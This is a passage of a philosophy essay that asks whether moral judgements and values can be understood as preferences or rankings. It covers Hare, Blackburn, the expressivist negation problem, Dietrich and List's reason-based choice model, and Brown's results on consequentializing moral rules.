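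This position supports the scale claim more than any other in the debate, because ideals and tastes go into one sum and count by their strength. But combining them this way is also the step people find hardest to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it seemed implausible that merely prescribing universally could commit someone to such a distinctive ethical theory. Most opponents of torture, for instance, don't think their case would be weaker if torturers enjoyed their work more.

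The word "overriding" causes a separate problem, because it seems to rule out moral weakness of will, in which someone judges that she ought to visit a friend but knowingly goes to a concert instead. Hare first replied that such people either are psychologically unable to act on their judgement or are using "ought" in a weakened sense.

Hare gives a better answer in the 1978 lecture, where he separates two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people rely on simple principles from their upbringing, such as "keep your promises". At the critical level, they work out what to do when those principles conflict or don't fit the case. Hare imagines that he has promised his children a picnic when an old friend from Australia turns up in Oxford for one afternoon. He may decide that he ought to show the friend the colleges, and still feel that he is wronging the children. He would then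 be breaking a principle he still holds, so that principle is not overriding. Hare therefore concludes that only critical principles are overriding, and admits that people can also set an intuitive principle aside to satisfy their appetites.

This is much more realistic, but it weakens the definition. Most everyday moral judgements are intuitive, so overridingness no longer distinguishes them from other preferences, leaving only universality to do so.

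### Blackburn's stable attitudes

Blackburn (1998), in *Ruling Passions*, bases his account on moral emotions, including guilt, shame and disgust. On his view, a moral attitude is more stable than a liking and comes with attitudes towards people who don't share it. For example, Maria dislikes olives but doesn't mind that Joseph eats them. She disapproves of breaking promises, and she also disapproves of Joseph if he thinks promises don't matter. She would be dismayed if she started to think so herself.

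This view resembles Armstrong's proposal that the extra weight of morals comes from meta-preferences. It also explains why the boundary between taste and morality is blurred, since attitudes vary in how stable they are and in how much people care whether others share them. But it also seems to fit some tastes. An opera lover may keep her taste for life, dread losing it and look down on people who lack it, yet not think they are doing anything wrong.

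Blackburn's view supports the attitude claim more directly than Harsanyi's or Hare's, because it treats a moral judgement as an attitude the person actually has, of the same broad kind as her likings. It doesn't support the scale claim, since strength of feeling and stability don't provide a common unit. It supports the form claim only if these attitudes are comparisons, and disapproval, at least on the surface, is not a comparison.

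### Olives and torture

The main alternative, cognitivism, is that a moral judgement is a belief. Maria believes that visiting is better, or that it is her duty, much as she believes that the hospital is north of the river. Such a belief could be false even if she were calm, consistent and well informed about everything else. A cognitivist rejects the attitude claim but can accept the form claim, because the content of a belief may be a comparison. (Lewis's result about desire and belief doesn't decide between the two sides.)

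We can test these views by looking at disagreements. If Maria says "I don't like olives" and Joseph says "I do", both can be right, so they have nothing to argue about. If she says that torture is always wrong and he says that it sometimes isn't, they seem to contradict each other. Subjectivism, the simplest version of the preference view, fails this test because it takes "torture is wrong" to report only the speaker's own disapproval, which would mean that Maria and Joseph could both be right about torture too.

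Expressivists try to avoid this result by distinguishing reporting an attitude from expressing it. On their view, someone who calls torture wrong expresses disapproval without stating that she disapproves. Jackson and Pettit (1998), in *A problem for expressivism*, note that A. J. Ayer introduced expressivism as an improvement on subjectivism for ethical sentences. But if moral sentences don't describe anything, expressivists need another explanation of how two of them can conflict. One explanation, which goes back to Charles Stevenson in 1937, is that intentions can conflict as well as beliefs. If a woman intends her family to move to another city and her husband intends them to stay, the couple disagree even if they share every belief about both cities.

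Maria and Joseph don't disagree about olives in this way, because her preference is about what she eats and his is about what he eats. They would disagree if they had to share a pizza. This suggests that Hare and Blackburn were right to add something to bare preference. A universal prescription covers what everyone does, so two people's prescriptions can be about the same thing. Blackburn's attitudes towards people who don't share one's attitudes have a similar effect. On Harsanyi's account, Maria and Joseph would calculate the same averages from the same utilities. If they still differed about the bus, one of them would have made a mistake or failed to be impartial.

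So the test rules out subjectivism and bare preference, but not universal preference. Still, two people arguing about torture usually think that one of them must be mistaken, unlike two people who want different pizzas. This supports cognitivism, though not decisively, because people could be wrong about what their moral arguments involve. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, doubts that some alternatives to simple relativism solve the problem of disagreement as easily as promised.

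### The negation problem

Expressivists also have trouble explaining what "not" does in moral sentences. If "eating meat is wrong" expresses disapproval of eating meat, they must say what "eating meat is not wrong" expresses. This is a simple case of the Frege–Geach problem, which is to explain what moral words mean inside longer sentences.

Schroeder (2008), in *How expressivists can and should solve their problem with negation*, builds on Nicholas Unwin's observation that a "not" can go in three places in "Maria thinks that eating meat is wrong", but only two in "Maria disapproves of eating meat".

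| What Maria thinks | Her attitude |
| --- | --- |
| She thinks that eating meat is wrong | She disapproves of eating meat |
| She does not think that eating meat is wrong | She does not disapprove of eating meat |
| She thinks that eating meat is not wrong | ? |
| She thinks that not eating meat is wrong | She disapproves of not eating meat |

If she has never considered the matter, the second row is true of her and the third is not. Disapproval is either present or absent, and its absence doesn't show whether she has decided that meat is acceptable or has no view.

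Schroeder proves that the missing attitude can't be disapproval of something else if the conflict between these sentences works like the conflict between beliefs. Two beliefs conflict when their contents are incompatible, and he assumes the same holds for disapproval.

1. "Eating meat is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some x. It conflicts with "eating meat is wrong", so x must be incompatible with eating meat.
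2. "Not eating meat is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some y. By the same reasoning, y must be incompatible with not eating meat.
3. Anyone who does x therefore doesn't eat meat, and anyone who does y does. So x and y are incompatible with each other.
4. The two sentences should then conflict. But they don't, because someone can consistently think that people may eat meat or not, as they like.

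An expressivist can introduce a second attitude, tolerance, and put it in the empty cell. Schroeder replies that this doesn't explain why it is inconsistent to disapprove of a thing and tolerate it. Someone who believes something and also believes its opposite has one attitude towards two incompatible contents. Disapproval and tolerance are two attitudes towards the same content, so their inconsistency can't be explained in the same way. The expressivist will also need further attitudes for "and", "or", and every combination of them with "not", and will have to explain why each conflicts with others.

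### Replacing disapproval with a ranking

In *Negation for expressivists*, James Dreier (2006) uses strict preference to define both indifference and indecision. Silk (2015) describes and criticises this proposal in *How to Be an Ethical Expressivist*. On Dreier's account, a person is indifferent between two options if she prefers neither to the other, and anything she ranks above or below one she ranks the same way relative to the other. If she prefers neither but the second condition isn't met, she is undecided. For example, someone may prefer eleven jellybeans to ten but have no preference between a doughnut and either amount. She is undecided between the doughnut and the ten jellybeans, because she ranks eleven jellybeans above ten but not above the doughnut.

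In Silk's counterexample, Chip has never thought about whether vanilla or chocolate ice cream is better. He prefers either flavour to being stabbed, and winning the lottery to either flavour. If these are all his preferences, Dreier's definition counts him as indifferent between the flavours, though he has no view. Dreier recognised this difficulty and answered that people normally have enough other preferences, especially about gambles, to distinguish indifference from having no view. Silk objects that asking Chip about gambles may cause him to form a view he didn't have.

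Silk therefore starts from weak preference, the relation ≽. Any two options A and B then allow four possibilities:

| A ≽ B | B ≽ A | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | A is strictly preferred |
| No | Yes | B is strictly preferred |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | A gap |

Chip's ranking doesn't compare vanilla and chocolate, whereas Maria's moral ranking places the concert and staying at home equally high. Strict preference alone can't distinguish the last two rows, because in both, neither option is strictly preferred.

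Silk then borrows a standard analysis of "must" and "may" from linguistics, which ranks the ways the world could be and considers the best ones, meaning those that no other outranks. If someone thinks that eating meat is wrong, none of the best worlds in her ranking contains meat-eating. If she thinks that it isn't wrong, at least one of the best worlds does. No ranking can fit both views, so nobody can coherently hold both. If she thinks that people may eat meat or not, some of the best worlds contain meat-eating and others don't. This solves the problem in Schroeder's proof with one basic attitude and no separate attitude of tolerance.

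But a gap in a ranking can't represent having no view. Suppose that Maria's ranking leaves worlds with and without meat-eating uncompared, and that nothing else outranks either. Both are then among the best, so the ranking represents her as thinking that eating meat is not wrong, even though she may never have thought about it. Silk also points out that a gap can represent a firm opinion, as when a parent who can save only one of two children has considered the choice and regards their lives as incomparable.

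His solution is to describe an undecided person with several rankings, one for each way she could make up her mind. If eating meat is wrong on all of these rankings, she thinks it is wrong. If it is permissible on all of them, she thinks it is not wrong. If it is wrong on only some, she has no view. Silk connects this with behaviour, saying that an undecided person will put off choosing if she can, while an indifferent person will choose either option and treat the two alike in other choices.

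So a ranking with ties and gaps solves much of the negation problem, but representing a person's moral opinions may take a set of rankings rather than just one. Silk's theory supports this slightly looser version of the form claim, and it supports the attitude claim if weak preference isn't itself a belief. Silk says most philosophers think that weak preference needn't be a belief that one thing is at least as good as another. If it were, he would have explained moral judgements in terms of other evaluative beliefs, which cognitivists would accept.

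#### What remains to explain

Schroeder had already objected that Dreier's version takes for granted that disapproving of something conflicts with tolerating it. Silk can answer that he defines both in terms of weak preference, so the conflict follows from the logic of that one attitude. He admits that someone still has to explain why preferences are incoherent when no ranking can represent them, but he thinks decision theorists face that question anyway. This seems fair, although the question will be harder to answer if philosophers such as Temkin are right to doubt that betterness is transitive.

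Schroeder's own solution, in *Being for*, does not use rankings. He analyses disapproval of eating meat as being in favour of blaming people for it. This provides the missing third place for "not", because someone can be in favour of not blaming people for it. *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem* (2021) defends treating the clash between assent and dissent as basic instead of explaining it, on the grounds that rival theories also have to take some attitude as basic. If either approach works, expressivists can explain "not" without treating moral judgements as preferences between options.

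Even if Silk has explained why one person can't coherently think that eating meat both is and isn't wrong, he hasn't explained why two people disagree when one thinks it is wrong and the other thinks it isn't. A ranking in which all of Maria's best dinners contain olives and some of them don't would be just as incoherent. Yet if all of her best dinners contain olives and none of Joseph's do, they don't disagree. To explain why people with opposing moral views about torture do disagree, an expressivist still needs something like Hare's universality or Blackburn's attitudes towards other people.

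## Do values rank outcomes, or give the reasons for ranking them?

Suppose Maria says that honesty is one of her values. She isn't comparing two evenings or two policies, so it isn't obvious what ranking she could be reporting. Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "values" for at least three things:

- a ranking of outcomes, as when someone says that by Maria's values a world with less lying is a better one;
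- a ranking of values by importance, as when Maria puts honesty above ambition;
- the considerations that explain why an outcome ranks where it does, as when Maria thinks less of a plan because it involves a lie.

The form claim is true by definition if "values" means outcome rankings or importance rankings, but it is much less obvious for considerations such as honesty.

### Ranking values by importance

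Psychologists mostly study how important values are to people. In a survey published in 1973, Milton Rokeach gave respondents two lists of eighteen values and asked them to rank each list by importance as guiding principles in their lives. One list contained goals, such as freedom and a comfortable life, and the other contained ways of behaving, such as being honest or ambitious. In a survey published in 1992, Shalom Schwartz instead asked people to rate more than fifty values from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's average rating before comparing people, because he is interested in how important a value is relative to the person's other values.

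An importance ranking orders values in general, without specifying how much of each is at stake. If Maria ranks honesty above a comfortable life, it doesn't follow that she would give up her house to avoid a white lie. To get from her ranking of values to a ranking of outcomes, we would need to know how much comfort she would give up to avoid a lie of a given seriousness.

### Is "good" only "better" in disguise?

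The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences contrasts preferences with concepts like "good", which evaluate one item at a time. "Honesty is good", for example, contains no comparative. But Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, argues that anything we can say with "good" we can also say with "better than". The same isn't true of width and "wider than". "The Mississippi is wide" means that it is wider than a typical river, but "an electron has no width" means more than that nothing is narrower, because width has an absolute zero. Broome therefore looks for an absolute zero of goodness, a point dividing good things from bad ones that the betterness ranking doesn't already fix.

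Most value claims that seem non-comparative turn out to be comparisons. "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that forgetting it would have been worse. In one common sense, a life is worth living if going on living is better for the person than dying now.

The hardest case comes from Derek Parfit, who held that causing someone to exist can be good for her even though it can't be better for her. If she had never existed, there would have been nobody for that to be worse for. Broome suspects that Parfit is comparing her life with an empty one, which contains none of the things that make a life go well or badly. This would give goodness a zero that doesn't come from the betterness ranking. Broome replies with the case of someone who is unconscious all her life. Her life is empty, but we can still ask whether it would have been better if she had never lived. If so, we would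 surely call her life bad, even though it sits at the supposed zero. Broome concludes that an empty life has zero wellbeing, but that this doesn't settle whether it has zero goodness.

This is a good argument against that candidate, but it can't rule out every other candidate. Broome also gives a comparative test for the good things in life. Pleasure is one of them if and only if a life with more of it is better than one with less, other things equal. We could test honesty in the same way, which suggests that a ranking of outcomes might contain the considerations behind it after all.

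Something can pass this test without being good because of the ranking. For the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (2023), to call something good is to say that it has properties that provide reasons, so the properties come before the ranking. Rast (2024), in *Better-Making Properties and the Objectivity of Value Disagreement*, identifies values with structures of comparison, but argues that whenever one thing is better than another, some property must make it better. If John and Mary are friends in one state of affairs and not in another, their friendship can make the first state better. It can also be valuable for its own sake, whether or not anyone compares the two states.

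### Two tenants who agree about three flats

Ann and Ben are each looking for a flat. Ann values quiet and Ben values low rent. An agent shows them Flats 1, 2 and 3, and both rank the flats in that order.

| Flat | Quiet (out of 10) | Monthly rent in euros | Ann's place for it among all four | Ben's place for it among all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 500 | 2nd | 1st |
| 2 | 5 | 700 | 3rd | 2nd |
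| 3 | 2 | 900 | 4th | 3rd |
| 4 | 10 | 1000 | 1st | 4th |

The agent could know how Ann and Ben each rank the first three flats and still not know who would want Flat 4. If he knew that Ann cares about quiet and Ben about rent, he could place Flat 4 in each of their rankings.

A defender of the form claim can correctly answer that the agent's rankings were too short. If they covered every possible flat, they would include pairs that differ only in quiet, and Broome's test would show that Ann cares about quiet and Ben doesn't. But Ann has never ranked every possible flat. When she sees a new one, she works out where it belongs from what she cares about. We construct the long ranking from her values, so it can represent them without explaining her choices.

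### Valuing as more than ranking

Some philosophers think that even the longest ranking would leave out most of what it is to value something. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argued that we should value different things in different ways, as well as to different degrees. We love some things, and we respect, admire or simply use others. Suppose Maria ranks an evening with her friend above any concert, but only because the friend is so entertaining. Maria ranks her friend high enough, but on Anderson's view she values her friend in the wrong way.

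According to Samuel Scheffler in *Equality and Tradition*, to value something a person has to believe that it is valuable, be emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it, and treat facts about it as reasons for acting. Maria, for example, may think birdwatching is thoroughly worthwhile but not value it, because she doesn't care about it at all. She isn't being irrational, since nobody has the time or the feelings for everything worthwhile. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir (2020) similarly describes valuing as an attitude that underlies stable dispositions to feel, act, deliberate and pay attention.

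These accounts count against the attitude claim. If Scheffler is right, valuing a friend includes a judgement of value, but it is neither a preference nor a judgement that one thing is better than another.

Differences in feeling are a weaker objection to the claim that values take the form of rankings. Suppose Maria and a nurse rank everything that could happen to Maria's sick friend in the same order, but Maria dreads every phone call while the nurse sleeps well. The ranking is accurate for both, though it represents only the part of valuing that compares outcomes.

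### Deriving the ranking from reasons

The decision theorists Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, describe how considerations could produce a ranking. Their model consists of the set of properties that motivate a person at a given time and a weighing relation, which ranks bundles of properties. She prefers one option to another exactly when the first option's bundle of motivating properties ranks above the second's.

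In Dietrich and List (2010), *Where do preferences come from?*, the example is a choice of cakes. The person's weighing relation is

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { },

where the last bundle is empty. When both properties motivate her, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. When only sweetness does, she prefers the sweet one. Her preference has reversed, but her weighing relation hasn't changed.

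Dietrich and List prove that a person's preferences fit this model if they meet two conditions:

1. She is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties.
2. If a further property starts to motivate her and neither of two options has it, her preference between those two stays the same.

Someone who begins to care about having Bordeaux with dinner, for instance, shouldn't change her ranking of two dinners without wine.

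The proof also assumes that if two sets of properties can each motivate a person, so can the set of properties they share. The model does rule out some rankings. For example, if at most three properties can motivate a person at once, her ranking can have at most eight levels, because three properties make only 2³ = 8 bundles.

The model allows two explanations for Ann and Ben's disagreement. One is that they may weigh properties in the same way but attend to different ones. Suppose that for both of them each point of quiet adds 1 and each 100 euros of rent subtracts 1.

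| Flat | Quiet alone | Rent alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | −5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | −7 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | −9 | −7 |
| 4 | 10 | −10 | 0 |

If only quiet motivates Ann and only rent motivates Ben, each ranks the four flats as before. If quiet and rent came to motivate each of them, they would agree on the order 1, 4, 2, 3.

Ann and Ben may instead both already consider quiet and rent but weigh them differently. If Ann takes away a point for every 500 euros of rent, her totals are 7, 3.6, 0.2 and 8. If Ben takes away a point for every 10 euros, his are −42, −65, −88 and −90. The rankings are the same as before, but reminding Ann about the rent would now change nothing. Dietrich and List think that people can often settle the first kind of disagreement by discussing which properties are relevant. They leave open how far discussion can change the way someone weighs those properties.

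The same arithmetic shows that ranking values by importance doesn't determine which flat someone chooses. Suppose Carla takes away a point for every 200 euros of rent. Her totals for the four flats are 5.5, 1.5, −2.5 and 5, so she chooses Flat 1. Quiet changes her total by up to 8 points and rent by only 2.5. She and Ann could both sincerely say that quiet matters more to them than rent, but they would still choose different flats.

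Adding up points is also only a special case, because Dietrich and List allow the effect of one property to depend on others. Someone might welcome quiet in a city but find it dreary in a remote village. She would find it hard to say how important quiet is to her in general, as Rokeach's and Schwartz's methods would require.

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz regards the model as a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory, which evaluates options by their attributes, except that the model lets different attributes count in different situations. He objects that it leaves out many reasons. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but it rains whether or not one carries it, so the better outcome is better because one stays dry, not because it rains. This is a fair objection to the model as an account of reasons in general, but it matters less for values,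 because facts like rain are rarely among people's values.

### A ranking one level down

Dietrich and List offer an alternative reading of their own model, on which the ranking has only moved down one level, from flats to bundles of properties. On this reading, the weighing relation is a deeper and more stable preference between options as the person perceives them. Someone who sees no difference between a caffè latte and a flat white is indifferent between them. She may come to prefer one once she notices a difference, although her deeper preference hasn't changed. Dietrich and List think that psychology may have to decide between the two readings.

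The form claim is still partly right on either reading, because the weighing relation is a ranking. But that relation need not be transitive, even when all the preferences it produces are transitive. In one of their examples, every car on the market has exactly two of three properties. A Hummer is fast and big, a Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and a Hybrid is big and environmentally friendly.

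- When speed and size motivate the buyer, she prefers the Beetle to the Hybrid, so she weighs speed above size.
- When size and friendliness to the environment motivate her, she prefers the Hummer to the Beetle, so she weighs size above friendliness.
- When friendliness and speed motivate her, she prefers the Hybrid to the Hummer, so she weighs friendliness above speed.

Each time, she ranks the three cars transitively, but her weighing relation is cyclic. The cycle couldn't occur if there were also cars with only one of the properties, because she would have to place those cars in a single ranking whenever all three properties motivated her.

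The other ingredient, the set of motivating properties, isn't a ranking. Even if we knew how Ann weighs every bundle, we wouldn't know which properties motivate her today. They are also hard to infer from her preferences. Schwarz imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, when the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only cup colour motivates her predicts the same preference. He suggests defining the motivating properties as her reasons, but then we need to understand what a reason is before we can use the model.

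We could serve the coffee in a blue cup and see whether she still wants it. This test works when we can offer one property without the other, but the options people actually face often have both or neither. Dietrich and List mention an election in which the candidates who are at least 50 are also the ones with at least 25 years of political experience. A voter who cares about experience and one who distrusts the young will rank these candidates identically. To tell the two voters apart, a pollster would have to ask about a sixty-year-old beginner who isn't standing, or ask the voters for their reasons.

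## Can a moral rule be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes?

If Maria breaks her promise to visit her friend, someone who wants to rank only states of the world could say that the resulting state is worse because it contains a broken promise. Some philosophers think the same approach works for moral rules in general. They take a theory's verdicts about which acts are right and build a ranking of outcomes on which the right act always has the best outcome. They call this consequentializing, after consequentialism, the family of theories on which an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better outcome.

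An outcome here is everything that would be the case if a person did the act, including the act itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of a theory on which acts are right when they accord with God's will, and God wills that people keep the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist version of this theory ranks outcomes in which the person breaks no commandment above those in which she breaks one. It forbids the same acts, but it explains that lying is wrong because of how its outcome ranks rather than because it goes against God's will.

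If every plausible theory has a version like this, the form claim covers duties too, even though "lying is wrong" contains no comparative.

### Killing one to prevent five killings

A rule against killing one person to prevent more killings is a hard test for this method. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, sets out three versions of a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson.

In the first version, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers. Maria is on a footbridge beside a large man, and she can save the five only by pushing him to his death in front of the trolley. Most people think she mustn't. A ranking that counts only deaths favours pushing, but a ranking of whole outcomes can also count the killing. If it ranks one killing as worse than five accidental deaths, it gives the right verdict, and everyone can share that ranking.

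In the second version, a villain named Victor started the trolley to murder the workers. Both outcomes now contain killings, either one by Maria or five by Victor. Robert Nozick discussed this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A theory that minimises the total number of rights violations, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", would require Maria to push. Nozick described an alternative that treats rights as side constraints, limits on what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of reducing rights violations.

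Brown (2011) argues in *Consequentialize This* that no ranking shared by Maria and Victor can give the right verdict for both of them. Let A be a world in which Maria kills one person and Victor kills nobody, and B a world in which Victor kills five and Maria kills nobody. The rule requires B if Maria has to choose between the two worlds, but A if Victor does. A shared ranking that places one killing by Maria below five by Victor therefore gives the right verdict for Maria but not for Victor. To be right for both, it would have to place B above A and A above B, which is impossible.

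Brown assumes that any agent could face a choice between any worlds, and admits that this is unrealistic. Perhaps Victor could never face a choice between these two worlds. A defender of a shared ranking might then say that killing someone *in order to prevent killings* is worse, from everybody's point of view, than five ordinary murders. But suppose Maria could kill one person to stop five other people from each committing a preventive killing. The rule still forbids it, but the shared ranking now favours it, because five preventive killings are worse than one. To forbid Maria's act, the ranking would need to put it in an even worse category, and it would need another category when the same problem arose for killings like hers.

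In 1982 the economist Amartya Sen proposed that a ranking of outcomes should take account of violated rights. He also let the ranking depend on who is ranking. On an agent-relative ranking of this kind, Maria ranks outcomes first by how many people she kills and then by how many people others kill, while Victor puts his own killings first. Maria therefore ranks B above A, and Victor ranks A above B. They don't contradict each other, just as Maria didn't contradict herself by having one ranking for enjoyment and another for morality. A bystander, who kills nobody in either world, would rank A above B.

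In the third version, Maria started the trolley herself, intending to murder the workers, and has since repented. She will have killed one person if she pushes the man and five if she doesn't. Even a ranking relative to Maria favours pushing, because it counts all her killings together, but the rule forbids it. Muñoz notes that the ranking would therefore have to be relative to the time as well as the agent.

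Giving different weights to killings on different days doesn't avoid this either. Suppose four worlds differ only in how many people Maria kills through her actions on each day.

| World | Killed by Monday's acts | Killed by Tuesday's acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 5 |
| R | 1 | 0 |
| S | 5 | 0 |

Other things equal, fewer killings are better, so P ≻ Q and R ≻ S. On Monday, Maria may not kill one person to stop herself from killing five on Tuesday, so Q ≻ R. On Tuesday, she may not kill one person to stop the trolley she started on Monday, so S ≻ P. Together these rankings form a circle: P ≻ Q ≻ R ≻ S ≻ P.

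The circle disappears if Maria has a separate ranking for each day and counts that day's killings first. Monday's ranking is P ≻ Q ≻ R ≻ S, and Tuesday's is R ≻ S ≻ P ≻ Q. Both are transitive, and each gives the right verdict on its day.

Dreier (1993) described the general method, which is to take whatever features of an action a theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences". If the theory forbids promise-breaking absolutely, then in the ranking no amount of any other good can make up for a broken promise. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this method works for any plausible non-consequentialist theory.

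### Theories that no shared ranking fits

Brown takes the opposite view. He counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds, the same for all agents and all choices, such that the right options are always the highest-ranked ones available. He proves that a theory has such a ranking exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: which options are right doesn't depend on who is choosing.
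- No moral dilemmas: at least one available option is always right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in some choice, y is never right when x is available.

The ranking counts x as at least as good as y (x ≽ y) when x is right in a choice between just those two. It is complete because there are no dilemmas, and it is the same for everyone because of agent neutrality. To show that the ranking is transitive, suppose that x ≽ y and y ≽ z but not x ≽ z.

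1. In a choice between x and z, only z is right. By dominance, x is then wrong in a choice among all three.
2. If y were right in that choice, x would have to be wrong in a choice between x and y, which contradicts x ≽ y. So y is wrong too.
3. If z were right, y would have to be wrong in a choice between y and z, which contradicts y ≽ z. So z is also wrong.
4. All three options are now wrong, which is a moral dilemma, and the second condition excludes those.

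Side constraints violate agent neutrality. A theory violates dominance if it requires only that outcomes be good enough. In Brown's example, an option is right if it contains at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative.

| Option | Well-being | Verdict when the third option contains 120 | Verdict when the third option contains 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 100 | Right | Right |
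| Second | 80 | Wrong | Right |

When the third option contains 120, the threshold is 96, so the first option is right and the second is wrong. When the third contains 60, the threshold falls to 80, and both are right. No fixed ranking of worlds can produce this pattern, because the first two options are the same in both cases.

Moral dilemmas are a problem for attempts to rewrite moral rules as rankings of outcomes. Suppose a theory forbids breaking promises under any circumstances, and Maria has promised to be in two places at once, so whatever she does is wrong. But a complete and transitive ranking of any finite set of options places at least one at the top, and consequentialism permits that option.

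Brown argues that an incomplete ranking wouldn't make all of Maria's options wrong. If the ranking left them uncompared, none would be at least as good as all the others, but he thinks consequentialists should permit any option that nothing outranks. In his example, he promises to show a visitor one of the very most impressive sights in Britain and takes her to Salisbury Cathedral. She can complain if she learns that some other sight is more impressive, but not if she learns only that the cathedral and Stonehenge can't be compared. On this standard, too, a finite set of options always contains something permissible.

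Martin Peterson suggested representing a moral dilemma by ranking the options in a circle, so that each is worse than another and all are wrong. This captures the dilemma but gives up transitivity. Dreier denies that a plausible theory contains such dilemmas. Brown agrees with Dreier about this but concludes that consequentialism isn't empty, because it implies an answer to whether such dilemmas are possible.

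#### One ranking of positions

Someone could try to restore a shared ranking by ranking pairs, each consisting of a world and a person in it. Everyone could then have the same aim, as runners in a race all aim to win, though a different result counts as winning for each. Brown objects that this never yields exactly one ranking. The rule against killing determines how A and B compare from Maria's position and from Victor's, but not how Maria's position in A compares with Victor's in B, because nobody ever chooses between those two. So if one ranking of pairs fits the theory, many others fit equally well.

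Brown concludes that, under such a theory, there is no single good that everyone should maximise. The form claim can still be true, because it requires only that each judgement belong to a ranking from some point of view. The scale claim is harder to defend, because a common ranking would need comparisons between Maria and Victor that the rule doesn't supply.

Some philosophers doubt that constraints need agent-relative value. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they produce more good, has agent-neutral versions. Nathan Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that agent-neutral value is logically consistent with constraints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his approach distinguishes outcomes partly by how they are presented, so "I kill one person" and "Maria kills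 one person" could rank differently for Maria even when both are about her. This puts the relativity into the description of the outcomes instead of the ranking, so the agent's point of view is still part of what people rank. That may be enough for consequentialists who want a single theory of value.

### The second-largest slice of cake

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, ask which theories can be written as a ranking that need not be complete or transitive. Adapting a theorem by Marcel Richter, they find that a theory can be written this way if and only if it meets one condition. The condition is that an available option x must be right in a given choice if, for each option available in that choice, x is right in some choice that also includes that option.

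Sen's example of a rule of politeness fails this test. At a dinner party, a guest may take any slice of cake except the biggest. She may take the medium slice when there are large, medium and small ones, but not when the large slice has gone, because the medium one is then the biggest. Both remaining slices were available in the first choice, so under the condition the medium one should still be allowed in the second. No ranking of slices, however loose, can produce both results.

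The obvious response is to describe the options more fully, so that taking the medium slice when a larger one is left is a different option from taking it when it is the largest. Dietrich and List prove that this always works if there is no limit on what the descriptions can include. If each option's description includes the whole situation, no option occurs in more than one choice. The permissible options in each choice can then be ranked equally, above the impermissible ones. But this ranking only restates the theory's verdicts and can't be used to predict new ones.

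They prefer to use their model of motivating properties and a weighing relation, replacing "motivating" with "morally relevant". Some morally relevant properties, such as being the biggest slice on offer, depend on the situation as well as the option. Including these properties lets the model represent the rule of politeness without a separate ranking for each dinner party.

The same method works for a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine of them if Jim, who is passing by, kills one. Dietrich and List use two kinds of property, the number of deaths and whether the option involves a killing by the chooser. Any bundle without a killing by the chooser outweighs any bundle with one, and otherwise a bundle with fewer deaths outweighs one with more. Jim must therefore refuse, although ten people will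 die. When the captain is the chooser, killing the ten is a killing by the chooser, so it is wrong for him.

Jim and the captain get different verdicts from the same list of properties and the same weighing relation. This is much better than giving each person a separate ranking. But the theory now ranks bundles of properties instead of outcomes, as it did for Ann and Ben's flats. Dietrich and List classify it as non-consequentialist because "by the chooser" isn't a property of the outcome alone.

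Without restrictions on the properties, Dietrich and List's model can represent any set of verdicts, using properties such as "being this option in this situation". With a fixed list of properties, the model can't represent some sets of verdicts, and can represent others only with a weighing relation that isn't transitive. Dietrich and List are unsure whether many plausible moral theories fall into this last group.

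### Does the ranking say anything?

*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats whether a theory should be consequentialized as a more important question than whether it can be. One worry is that a form that fits every theory gives no information about any of them. Nozick regarded this kind of rewriting as a gimmick. Outcomes are also not special in this respect, because theories can be rewritten in other terms too. For instance, someone could turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by adding that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure.

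Brown's theorem is a good reply to the worry that the ranking form has no content, as long as the ranking has to be the same for everyone and the descriptions of outcomes are fixed in advance. The form then excludes side constraints, dilemmas and thresholds. If the ranking can vary with the agent, the time and the other options, the worry seems right. Dreier accepts this consequence. He thinks a consequentialist theory and a non-consequentialist one with the same verdicts are two ways of writing one thing, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* disputes this, arguing that the method fails for Kantian and Aristotelian ethics because it either leaves out features that those theories treat as relevant, or includes them and no longer produces a substantive form of consequentialism.

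Portmore avoids triviality differently, by treating the ranking as a claim about which outcomes the agent ought to prefer. We already have opinions about what people ought to prefer, and these may conflict with a theory's verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theory on which a father ought to turn his daughter in to the police. If we think he ought to prefer the outcome in which he doesn't, we have to give up either that opinion or the theory's verdict. Because such conflicts are possible, the ranking does more than restate the theory, but the method may not reproduce every theory's verdicts exactly.

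#### What "better relative to Maria" means

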